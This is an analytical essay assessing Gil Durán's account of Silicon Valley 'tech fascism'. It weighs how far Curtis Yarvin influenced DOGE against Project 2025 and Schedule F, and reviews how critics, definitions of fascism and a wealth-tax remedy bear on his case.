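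A president who earns such sums from an industry he regulates has a serious conflict of interest, regardless of what people in that industry believe about democracy. Durán goes further and calls crypto a way for Silicon Valley to funnel money into politics. But two of the largest known buyers of World Liberty's tokens and shares are outside the circle he describes: Justin Sun, a Chinese-born entrepreneur, and a company backed by a senior member of Abu Dhabi's ruling family.

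### RAGE and the butterfly revolution

Yarvin had the idea behind RAGE before he coined the slogan in 2012. The Bulwark's *Curtis Yarvin's Cranky Yearnings* quotes a 2008 post in which he suggested letting the whole civil service retire on full pay. He thought nine out of ten would accept and "lick your hand like golden retrievers". His purpose was to change the regime, not to save money.

*The butterfly revolution* (2022), published in Yarvin's newsletter Gray Mirror, turned the idea into a sequence of steps. Trump's followers would first build a "regime in internal exile", a private and peaceful organisation that recruits voters, politicians and staff. Before his inauguration, Trump would then go on television to choose an experienced executive as chief executive. That person would run the executive branch "without any interference from the Congress or courts". Trump would act as chairman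 of the board, with no papers to sign but with the power to fire the chief executive.

The remaining steps are behind the newsletter's paywall, but Durán has published extracts. An "ideologically trained" army enters the agencies on temporary appointments, and its first job is to learn how the government works. Other recruits, whom Yarvin calls ninjas, go into journalism, universities and social media. The new regime closes many institutions but has to perform their real functions better than they did.

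Yarvin says Trump should take power "completely legally". In the same essay, he says a president should respect laws and court opinions but that only voters can hold him to account, which leaves little legal constraint on a president. He also assures readers that "this is not going to happen", because the real Trump lacks the nerve, but adds that somebody should do it.

### DOGE beside the plan

Durán compared the essay with DOGE in The Nerd Reich's *'Reboot' Revealed*, little more than two weeks into Trump's second term. He listed five steps that Yarvin and Musk had in common: install a chief executive, purge the bureaucracy, build a loyal army, dismantle democratic institutions and seize the media. He concluded that Musk was following the playbook "step by step". The historian Heather Cox Richardson quoted him on 5 February 2025 in a newsletter with millions of readers, as Durán recounts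 in *A sudden surge of interest*.

Nobody had elected Musk, and he reached into many agencies at once, as Yarvin's chief executive would. The White House told a court that he was only an adviser with no authority to make decisions, which was hard to believe. But Trump stayed active in governing, signing more than 140 executive orders in his first 100 days.

In January 2025 the administration offered most federal employees pay until September if they agreed to resign. This looks a lot like Yarvin's 2008 proposal, except that far fewer people accepted. Columbia Gorge News puts the number at about 129,000, roughly 6 percent of the workforce at the major agencies.

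*Federal Agency Workforce Changes* (2026), from Congress's audit office, the GAO, reports that nearly 378,000 people left 22 agencies during 2025 and about 127,000 joined, a net fall of more than 11 percent. CBPP, a left-leaning budget research group, calls this the largest one-year reduction in over 75 years, excluding temporary census workers. Official figures contradict the Fresh Air host's statement that DOGE "fires hundreds of thousands". The Office of Personnel Management classed only about 24,000 departures as involuntary, according to Bloomberg News' *Federal workforce’s toll after a year of DOGE and Trump* (2025). Many of the others resigned because they expected to lose their jobs anyway.

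Durán describes RAGE as replacing civil servants with loyalists, which is a poor match for what DOGE did. Yarvin wanted to staff a new state, but DOGE mostly left positions in the existing one vacant. According to *Agencies backfilled 20,600 employees who left government under the deferred resignation programs* (Newhouse, 2026), the personnel office pointed out that agencies had not replaced about 85 percent of the people who took the offer.

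Like the army Yarvin had imagined, DOGE sent small teams into agencies. But many of their members were young engineers, and Durán noticed at the time that Yarvin had imagined experienced people.

Musk helped to close USAID, the foreign aid agency, without having a better agency ready to replace it. Judges blocked some of DOGE's work. The administration was sometimes slow to obey them, but it usually appealed, and the Supreme Court let several of the cuts go ahead, whereas the executive Yarvin proposes would not need the courts' approval.

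**The media.** Durán matches what Yarvin's essay says about the media to Musk's purchase of Twitter. Musk disclosed his stake in the company on 4 April 2022, three days before Yarvin posted the essay, so Musk can't have got the idea from it.

Musk left at the end of May 2025 and was quarrelling publicly with Trump within days. That November, when asked about DOGE, the personnel director, Scott Kupor, said "That doesn't exist", according to Reuters' *Exclusive-DOGE 'doesn't exist' with eight months left on its charter* (2025). Two federal employees then told Fortune (2025) that DOGE's work was continuing. Its mandate expired on 4 July 2026, when it claimed savings of $215 billion, according to Mion (2026), in *DOGE website deactivates after reaching self-termination deadline*. The original promise was $2 trillion. Yarvin's plan allows the chairman to dismiss the chief executive, so Musk's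 departure is consistent with its rules, but Trump did not appoint a replacement.

### The officials who had read Yarvin

Resemblance alone does not show causation. Durán's best evidence of a connection comes from two DOGE advisers who spoke to Jamison and Dwoskin. One said it was "an open secret that everyone in policymaking roles has read Yarvin." An adviser also said that Yarvin had given the "most crisp articulation" of DOGE's purpose, and used Yarvin's word "cathedral" for the alliance of universities, press and government that DOGE wanted to weaken. This inside testimony is much stronger evidence of a connection than a shared investment.

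Durán's newsletter, The Nerd Reich, quoted an adviser in its headline *'Yarvin is the brain' behind DOGE, Washington Post reports*. But the adviser had first said that Musk, Vance, Trump and the others did not sit around a dinner table and decide to carry out Yarvin's ideas. According to the adviser, Yarvin's writing encouraged Musk's lieutenants to see budget cuts as part of something grander. Joshua Tait, a historian of conservatism, told the Post that DOGE would probably have existed without Yarvin, who spent years "creating a justifying framework for it." The political philosopher Danielle Allen, who debated Yarvin at Harvard, disagreed, saying she had "no question" that his work offers a blueprint.

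Durán concedes in his book that Trump may never have heard of Yarvin. Presidents often approve plans without knowing who first thought of them, so this does limited damage to his case. But the case then depends entirely on the intermediaries and on whether they had other plans available.

### Vought, Reagan and Twitter

Plans to overhaul the federal government also came from established conservatives. In 2023 the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, published a 900-page programme for the next Republican president under the name Project 2025. Russell Vought, who wrote its chapter on the president's office, later became Trump's budget director for the second time. In a 2023 speech, he had said he wanted bureaucrats to be "traumatically affected". Donald Devine, who co-wrote the personnel chapter, had run the federal personnel office under Ronald Reagan. Reagan had also asked a commission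 of business executives to find waste in government.

The plan to replace officials with loyalists has its own history inside the government. In October 2020 Trump signed the Schedule F order, which would have stripped many policy officials of their job protections. The idea came from James Sherk, a White House aide who had worked at the Heritage Foundation. Trump revived the order on his first day back in office, and in early 2026 his administration finished a rule that could cover about 50,000 posts. Schedule F comes closer to "replace them with our people" than anything Musk did.

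Musk had also used similar methods at Twitter, and no document ties DOGE nearly as closely to Yarvin. After buying the company, Musk laid off about half its staff, and later in November 2022 he emailed the rest an ultimatum under the heading "A Fork in the Road". Federal employees received their resignation offer in 2025 under almost the same heading.

Yarvin and the older conservatives disagree about the Department of Education, and the administration followed the conservative plan. Reagan campaigned to abolish the department in 1980, and Project 2025 called for its closure. Durán himself reports in The Nerd Reich's *Curtis Yarvin Fears His Authoritarian Fantasy Is Flopping* (2025) that Yarvin wanted to keep it and use its authority to remake the schools. The department lost over 45 percent of its employees in 2025, the steepest fall in GAO's figures.

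Durán includes Project 2025 in his account, treating Heritage as a partner of the technology investors. The Nerd Reich's *Elon Musk’s War With White House Tests MAGA-Tech Pact* acknowledges that both camps wanted the purge. That is a reasonable description of an alliance, but if both camps wanted the purge, we can't infer from it alone whose idea it was. Vought also had far more experience of how to carry one out.

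### How much Yarvin matters

Max Read, a journalist who covers the technology industry, argued in his newsletter Read Max that Yarvin's importance is often overstated. He wrote that Yarvin repackages complaints conservatives have made for 40 years, and that most reporting gets the direction of influence backwards, because Thiel already wanted power and Yarvin gave him an intellectual excuse. When the New York Times asked Yarvin whom he was advising during the transition, he said he had sent Andreessen a passage from the diary of one of Franklin Roosevelt's cabinet members. Read found this unimpressive. He was writing in January 2025, before most of DOGE's cuts, but he guessed that Yarvin's real audience was junior staff, which the Post's sources later supported.

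Barba-Kay (2025) had seen DOGE at work when he wrote *High Priest of the Dark Enlightenment* for the Hedgehog Review, but he still called the evidence that anyone in the administration was carrying out Yarvin's programme "scant and exaggerated". He thinks Yarvin matters for his style, a mixture of irony and contempt that some of the people now making policy have imitated. "Scant" seems fair for the programme as a whole, but it is too strong for the narrower claim that DOGE's staff had read Yarvin and liked what they read.

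The Bulwark takes a position in between. It rejects the idea of a master plan and argues that Yarvin gave investors a "permission structure", a set of reasons that let them change sides. In its account, he made it respectable among investors to distrust experts, cut government almost indiscriminately and tolerate an autocratic president. This explains why his readers could admire him without obeying him. The argument is difficult to test, though, because Andreessen gives other reasons for changing sides, including the Biden administration's treatment of crypto and AI companies.

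In Astral Codex Ten's *Moldbug Sold Out*, Scott Alexander suggests that Trump's movement benefited from Yarvin, rather than the reverse. He sees the movement as the kind of populism Yarvin once feared, and thinks Yarvin let it use his mystique to make ordinary autocratic habits look clever.

Some of the dispute is about what counts as influence. The conservative activist Chris Rufo wrote in 2025 that nobody in authority, not even a dogcatcher, "has ever publicly adopted his ideas". Durán replied in The Nerd Reich's *Panicked Curtis Yarvin—JD Vance guru—Plans to Flee USA* that this was false because Yarvin had inspired DOGE. Both could be right, since Rufo denied only public adoption, and the Post's source said that officials used Yarvin's theory "even if they can't admit it publicly".

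### Yarvin's complaint

Yarvin himself thinks the second Trump administration has gone badly. In March 2025 he gave it a C-, and he told the Post that DOGE was like an orchestra of chimpanzees attempting Wagner. He dismissed it all as a "vibes coup" in Ava Kofman's New Yorker profile, *Curtis Yarvin’s Plot Against America*. On 5 October he wrote that the second Trump revolution "is failing" and that he had to think about how to flee the country, a line he later deleted. By late December he was calling the administration a "tragedy" that had "already lost", according to Mediaite's *Philosopher Who Influenced JD Vance Calls the Trump Administration a ‘Tragedy’*. He predicted that Democrats would prosecute everyone involved.

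Durán told Fresh Air that underneath the panic, Yarvin is saying Trump must go "full authoritarian, full fascist" and make clear that he will not give up power. Yarvin's text supports much of this reading. He writes that Trump is afraid of full power and that only a sharp conflict or crisis could restore the lost momentum.

But Yarvin also complains that DOGE was too aggressive. He objected to the cuts at the National Science Foundation and the National Institutes of Health because he wanted to win scientists over with more money and less paperwork. He thinks a ruler has to win the loyalty of the educated class, and that Musk had only insulted it. Durán mentions some of these objections in his newsletter but left them out on the radio. They are only weak evidence against the claim that Musk was following Yarvin step by step, because Yarvin now has an obvious interest in keeping his distance.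 Allen doubts that he is "a reliable witness to his own views."

Durán added that Thiel "appears to be taking his advice", because he had bought a $12 million mansion in Argentina and was spending time there with his family. Thiel also took New Zealand citizenship in 2011, six years before Trump first took office, so he could not have done that to flee a Trump administration.

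## Reviews, the word "fascism" and Durán's method

Most early reviewers accepted Durán's account of how these ideas reached Washington. Publishers Weekly gave his book a starred review and called it a "transfixing debut", as Durán told subscribers in *A ‘transfixing debut’ with an ‘ominous look’ at tech*. Kirkus Reviews recommended it as a "detailed guidebook" and later put it among the best of 2026. Brian Tanguay praised Durán's "considerable research and incisive writing" in the California Review of Books. On 31 August the singer Jesse Welles released a song called "The Nerd Reich", which China Heritage says Durán's work inspired.

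Reviewers mainly valued the book as a synthesis. Book Marks, a website that collects extracts from reviews, quotes one reviewer who thought readers could already know many of the facts and still have "only a vague understanding of their larger significance." Barnes & Noble's page for the book quotes more of the same review, including the sentence "Their goal is nothing less than to destroy liberal democracy." The reviewer accepted Durán's claim about motive, which is the hardest of his claims to establish.

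Laura Miller of Slate was more careful. In extracts in The Week's *Book reviews*, she calls the book a "hair-raising compendium" but says Durán gives "perhaps too much credence" to the viability of the most authoritarian schemes. She also appears to be the unnamed critic at Book Marks who found "not a lot of original reporting" in it, since the extracts in both places use the phrase "much-needed". Her doubt about viability is fair, because Praxis has no territory and Próspera is fighting for its legal existence. Durán would probably accept the remark about reporting, since he describes his work as largely a survey of what these men read and think.

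Critics disagreed about whether the book covers too much or too little. One reviewer excerpted at Book Marks says its ambition and scope sometimes hamper it. Barrett (2026), in *Thinking About the ‘Tech Fascists’ and What to Do About Them*, complains that it is mostly about Thiel, although the publisher markets it as a book about Silicon Valley as a whole. He also wanted much less about *The Sovereign Individual*. Barrett shares Durán's low opinion of the men in the book, but he begins by asking whether anyone needs another book about them.

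Vetter (2026), in *Frightened Little Boys*, finds the men more ridiculous than Miller does. He calls their story a "grotesque pantomime" in which powerful people rediscover problems that humanity solved long ago. Vetter recognises that they could still do a lot of damage, because a foolish but well-funded plan can hurt people even if it fails.

### Is it fascism?

Capital & Main, a California news organisation, asked Durán to define "tech fascism" in an interview that the Times of San Diego published. He began by describing the rise of a cult of Silicon Valley billionaires. In passages of the book that Tanguay quotes, he writes of men who believe "their money and technology entitle them to rule", and who would impose hierarchy and subjugation on people they consider inferior. This amounts to rule by a rich minority that rejects democracy and equality. The definition is too broad because it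 would cover the Republic of Venice, which a closed group of wealthy families governed for centuries before fascism existed.

Historians usually require more before they call something fascist. Roger Griffin, a British historian, defines fascism as a populist ultranationalism built on a myth of national rebirth. *The Sovereign Individual* doesn't fit this definition because it celebrates the nation's decline. Srinivasan's network state doesn't fit it either, because it recruits members from any country. His gray shirts and mass parade look fascist but aren't nationalist. Musk comes closer to the definition because he has campaigned for the far-right party Alternative for Germany, and Barrett accuses him of whipping up "nativist furor".

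Robert Paxton's definition is more helpful to Durán. In *The Anatomy of Fascism* (2004), Paxton, an American historian, focused more on what fascists did than on what they wrote. He describes a mass party of nationalist militants, obsessed with decline and victimhood, who abandon democratic liberties and use violence to purify and expand the nation. The party works in an uneasy partnership with traditional elites. Rich investors clearly fit this definition, but as the elites who help the fascists. Trump's movement would have to be the fascist party, and Paxton resisted calling Trump a fascist until the attack on the Capitol in January 2021.

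In 2025, Naomi Klein and the writer and film-maker Astra Taylor proposed a variant, "end times fascism", for an elite that expects catastrophe and plans to survive it apart from everyone else. Alternet's *Whispers of the Nerd Reich* (2026) similarly describes rich men preparing for "what they believe is an inevitable global collapse." The variant fits bunkers and private cities better than Griffin's definition does, but it leaves out the promise of national rebirth that made the older movements popular.

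Two other labels fit more easily. The political scientist Jeffrey Winters describes oligarchy as the politics of very rich people defending their wealth. That covers Fairshake's election spending and Thiel's contributions to the fight against California's proposed billionaire tax, without anyone having to prove what the donors think about democracy. But it doesn't describe Yarvin, and it would apply equally to oil companies. Authoritarian libertarianism fits the ideas better, since Thiel's 2009 essay and Yarvin's shareholder state both put property above the vote. The economist Hans-Hermann Hoppe, whom Yarvin read closely, defended monarchy on similar grounds in 2001.

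"Libertarian" is an awkward word for these men, given Palantir's government contracts and Srinivasan's plans for the police. Kirkus's critic read the book as describing a kind of libertarianism that had turned into tech fascism. That fits Thiel, whose 2009 complaint about taxes and welfare was conventionally libertarian.

Barrett reviews Durán's book alongside *Muskism*, a 2026 book by the historian Quinn Slobodian and the technology writer Ben Tarnoff that takes a different approach. Slobodian and Tarnoff compare Musk with Henry Ford, who shared some of Hitler's hatreds but also promised workers rising wages and a car. Musk offers states and individuals self-reliance if they use his rockets, satellites and software. On this view, his power comes from other people's dependence on him, and he would keep it even if he held no political theory.

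"Fascism" describes the investors' alliance with Trump better than it describes their own writings. Durán has good reasons to compare those writings to fascism, including Andreessen's choice of Marinetti as a patron saint. But he applies the word to the whole circle, and the network state in particular has a different aim from any fascist government of the last century.

### Public statements and a shared plan

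Kevin Truong wrote in The San Francisco Standard that the idea of a "loosely organized cabal" of technology moguls overthrowing democracy would make a good political thriller. Tonya Mosley, the host of Fresh Air, told Durán that people would once have shelved a book like his with the conspiracy theories, but that the men had been stating their beliefs aloud for years (NPR Illinois transcript, 2026). Durán agreed and said that they "finally were comfortable to reveal their full selves".

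This is a good answer to the charge that Durán has imagined a secret, but a weaker one to the charge that he has imagined a plan, because people who publish similar opinions have not necessarily agreed to act together. Ordinary interests can also lead to joint action. Chicago Booth's podcast *Is Silicon Valley Turning Fascist?* discusses a New Republic article that calls taxes and regulation "only part of the story" of the billionaires' support for Trump. They may be only part of it, but they are a large part, and enough to explain why rival companies would fund the same candidates.

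Some coordination did happen in private. Ben Smith reported in Semafor in April 2025 that Andreessen and other investors had spent years in group chats with writers and political activists, and that the chats helped bring Silicon Valley closer to Trump. This supports Durán's picture of a connected circle, but one of the chats was already splitting over Trump's tariffs. Sacks complained that it had become worthless because its loudest members were deranged about the president.

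The men disagree on other subjects too:

- **Trade.** Srinivasan criticised the tariffs, and Musk called Trump's trade adviser Peter Navarro "dumber than a sack of bricks".
- **AI regulation.** Musk supported California's AI safety bill in 2024, while Andreessen's firm campaigned against it.
- **The future of the United States.** Andreessen's firm invests in American defence companies. Srinivasan expects American power to collapse, and in 2023 he bet $1 million that bitcoin would reach that price within 90 days as the dollar failed. He lost.

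Srinivasan's bet is better evidence of what he believes than most of the quotations in Durán's articles, because it cost him money. These disagreements make a single programme less likely, though they do not rule out a shared hostility to democracy, since allies often quarrel about policy. According to KQED, Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, attacks the investors for their transhumanism and other "weird ideas", so the wider coalition is even less united.

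It is even harder to derive a political programme from Thiel's religious lectures. In San Francisco in autumn 2025, he warned of an Antichrist who would take power by promising to protect humanity from technology and other dangers. In *Silicon Valley's Billionaire Cults Are Coming for Democracy*, Hayes introduces Durán with the claim that Thiel and others are repackaging anti-democratic ideas in Christian language. Barrett finds Thiel's interest in the subject "increasingly incoherent". If he is right, the lectures are better evidence of Thiel's state of mind than of what he will do next. They do have one consistent theme, a fear of world government, which goes back to his hope of escaping politics.

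### The bus-fuel passage

Yarvin's irony causes a different difficulty. In a 2008 post from *Patchwork*, his blog series about a world of cities owned by companies, he jokes about turning "wards", residents who cost more than they produce, into bus fuel. After saying he is kidding, he mocks the idea as naive thinking in the style of the novelist Ayn Rand. He objects that nobody would want to live in a city that ran its buses on the remains of its poor. He wants instead a "humane alternative to genocide", by which he means something that would remove unwanted people from society, as mass murder does, without the moral stigma.

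Quoting Yarvin's fuel joke without his disclaimer misrepresents him. But he disclaims only the method, on the grounds that it would put off the other residents, and he goes on treating the wards as a disposal problem. Durán is therefore right that the joke has a serious premise, though no official has proposed anything like Yarvin's virtual-reality cells.

The passage also changes as people retell it. The Week reports that Yarvin wanted a humane alternative to genocide for "Earth's supposed excess of unproductive individuals". This summary leaves out the joke and turns a thought experiment about one city into a view about the planet. Durán did not write that sentence, but his method depends on striking quotations, which are easier to repeat than their context.

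### Neutrality and access

Durán does not claim to be neutral. "A journalist can't be neutral in the face of fascism," he says in *The rise of The Nerd Reich* (2026), published by PIJI, an Australian organisation that supports public interest journalism. This is a respectable position, but it assumes that the circle is fascist, which is the question his book is supposed to settle. A reader who doubts that premise has no reason to accept his argument for dropping neutrality.

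Durán's years with Brown, Feinstein and Harris give readers a reason to examine what he selects, though they do not make his quotations false. He states this background openly, but Kirkus's critic missed it and called him a "longtime San Francisco tech reporter". Several of his mistakes and omissions run in the same direction: the first version of the New Republic article made Srinivasan sound worse than the recording did, his radio summary of Thiel's essay added groups that Thiel had not mentioned, and he did not mention Yarvin's objections to DOGE's cuts on air. A strong prior belief would produce this pattern without any dishonesty, and would also make it easy to overlook the Democratic donors who invested in the same projects.

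Durán sought the other side, but most of the men ignored his interview requests. Yarvin declined one and only then sent long emails. Durán can't be blamed for their silence, but it does not confirm his account either. Tan did respond publicly. Literary Hub's *How Silicon Valley Became a Center of Reactionary Anti-Democratic Politics* describes how Tan turned to criticizing Durán's work in the spring after Tan's "die slow" post.

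Critics disagree about how much the lack of access matters. A reviewer of *Gilded Rage*, Jacob Silverman's book on Musk and Silicon Valley, argues in a review quoted on Book Marks that public records can reveal only so much and that the revealing work will come from someone close to these men. One of Durán's own reviewers praises him for refusing to put access before accountability. Both have a point. Reporters who depend on access tend to write gently, and Durán found material in a public podcast that better-connected journalists had ignored. But his central claim is about what the men privately want, and a former employee's account or an internal email would be better evidence of that than another old essay.

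### Billionaires or democracy

Durán proposes taxing away the largest fortunes. Kirkus quotes his conclusion as "We can have billionaires, or we can have democracy." In a passage that Tanguay quotes, he argues that if a tiny group of men goes on stockpiling "the majority of the world's wealth", they will keep buying the power to subjugate everyone else.

The premise about wealth is wrong as written. Forbes counted about 3,000 billionaires in 2025, who together owned roughly $16 trillion, less than 5 percent of the world's household wealth. The argument can still hold, because even a small share of that total is far more than an election costs. Musk spent at least $291 million on the 2024 campaign, by Barrett's figures, and planned to spend another $100 million on the 2026 midterms.

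Heavy spending does not always win elections, however. In April 2025 Musk and groups he funded spent more than $20 million on a race for a seat on Wisconsin's Supreme Court, and their candidate lost by ten points. Moritz's candidate for mayor of San Francisco came fourth. Steve Rose of The Guardian sees another limit in the growing public opposition to data centres, which he hopes could be "a radicalizing moment". One critic at Book Marks finished Durán's book feeling hopeful, because voters can still reject the future it describes.

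Other countries are a problem for the strict version of Durán's choice. Sweden, for example, has more billionaires per head than the United States and scores higher on the main indices of democracy. Durán could reply that Swedish billionaires have fewer ways to use their money to gain political office, which is probably true. But that is an argument for limiting campaign spending and tightening conflict-of-interest rules, which would leave the fortunes in place. American courts have made spending limits very difficult to impose since the 1970s, so a tax may look more practical, although a federal wealth tax would also face a constitutional challenge.

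Taxing billionaires would also not address some of what Durán documents. Coinbase and Ripple could keep funding Fairshake from company accounts, and NASA would still need SpaceX's rockets no matter who owned the company's shares. Vought and the Heritage Foundation would still have their plans for the civil service.

The case for limiting great fortunes does not depend on Durán's account of the men's ideas. If one person can buy a decisive share of political power, citizens have reason to object even if that person admires democracy, because the fortune's next owner may not. Durán's evidence about Thiel and Yarvin makes the danger more vivid, but the most important evidence for his remedy is the record of campaign spending and government contracts.
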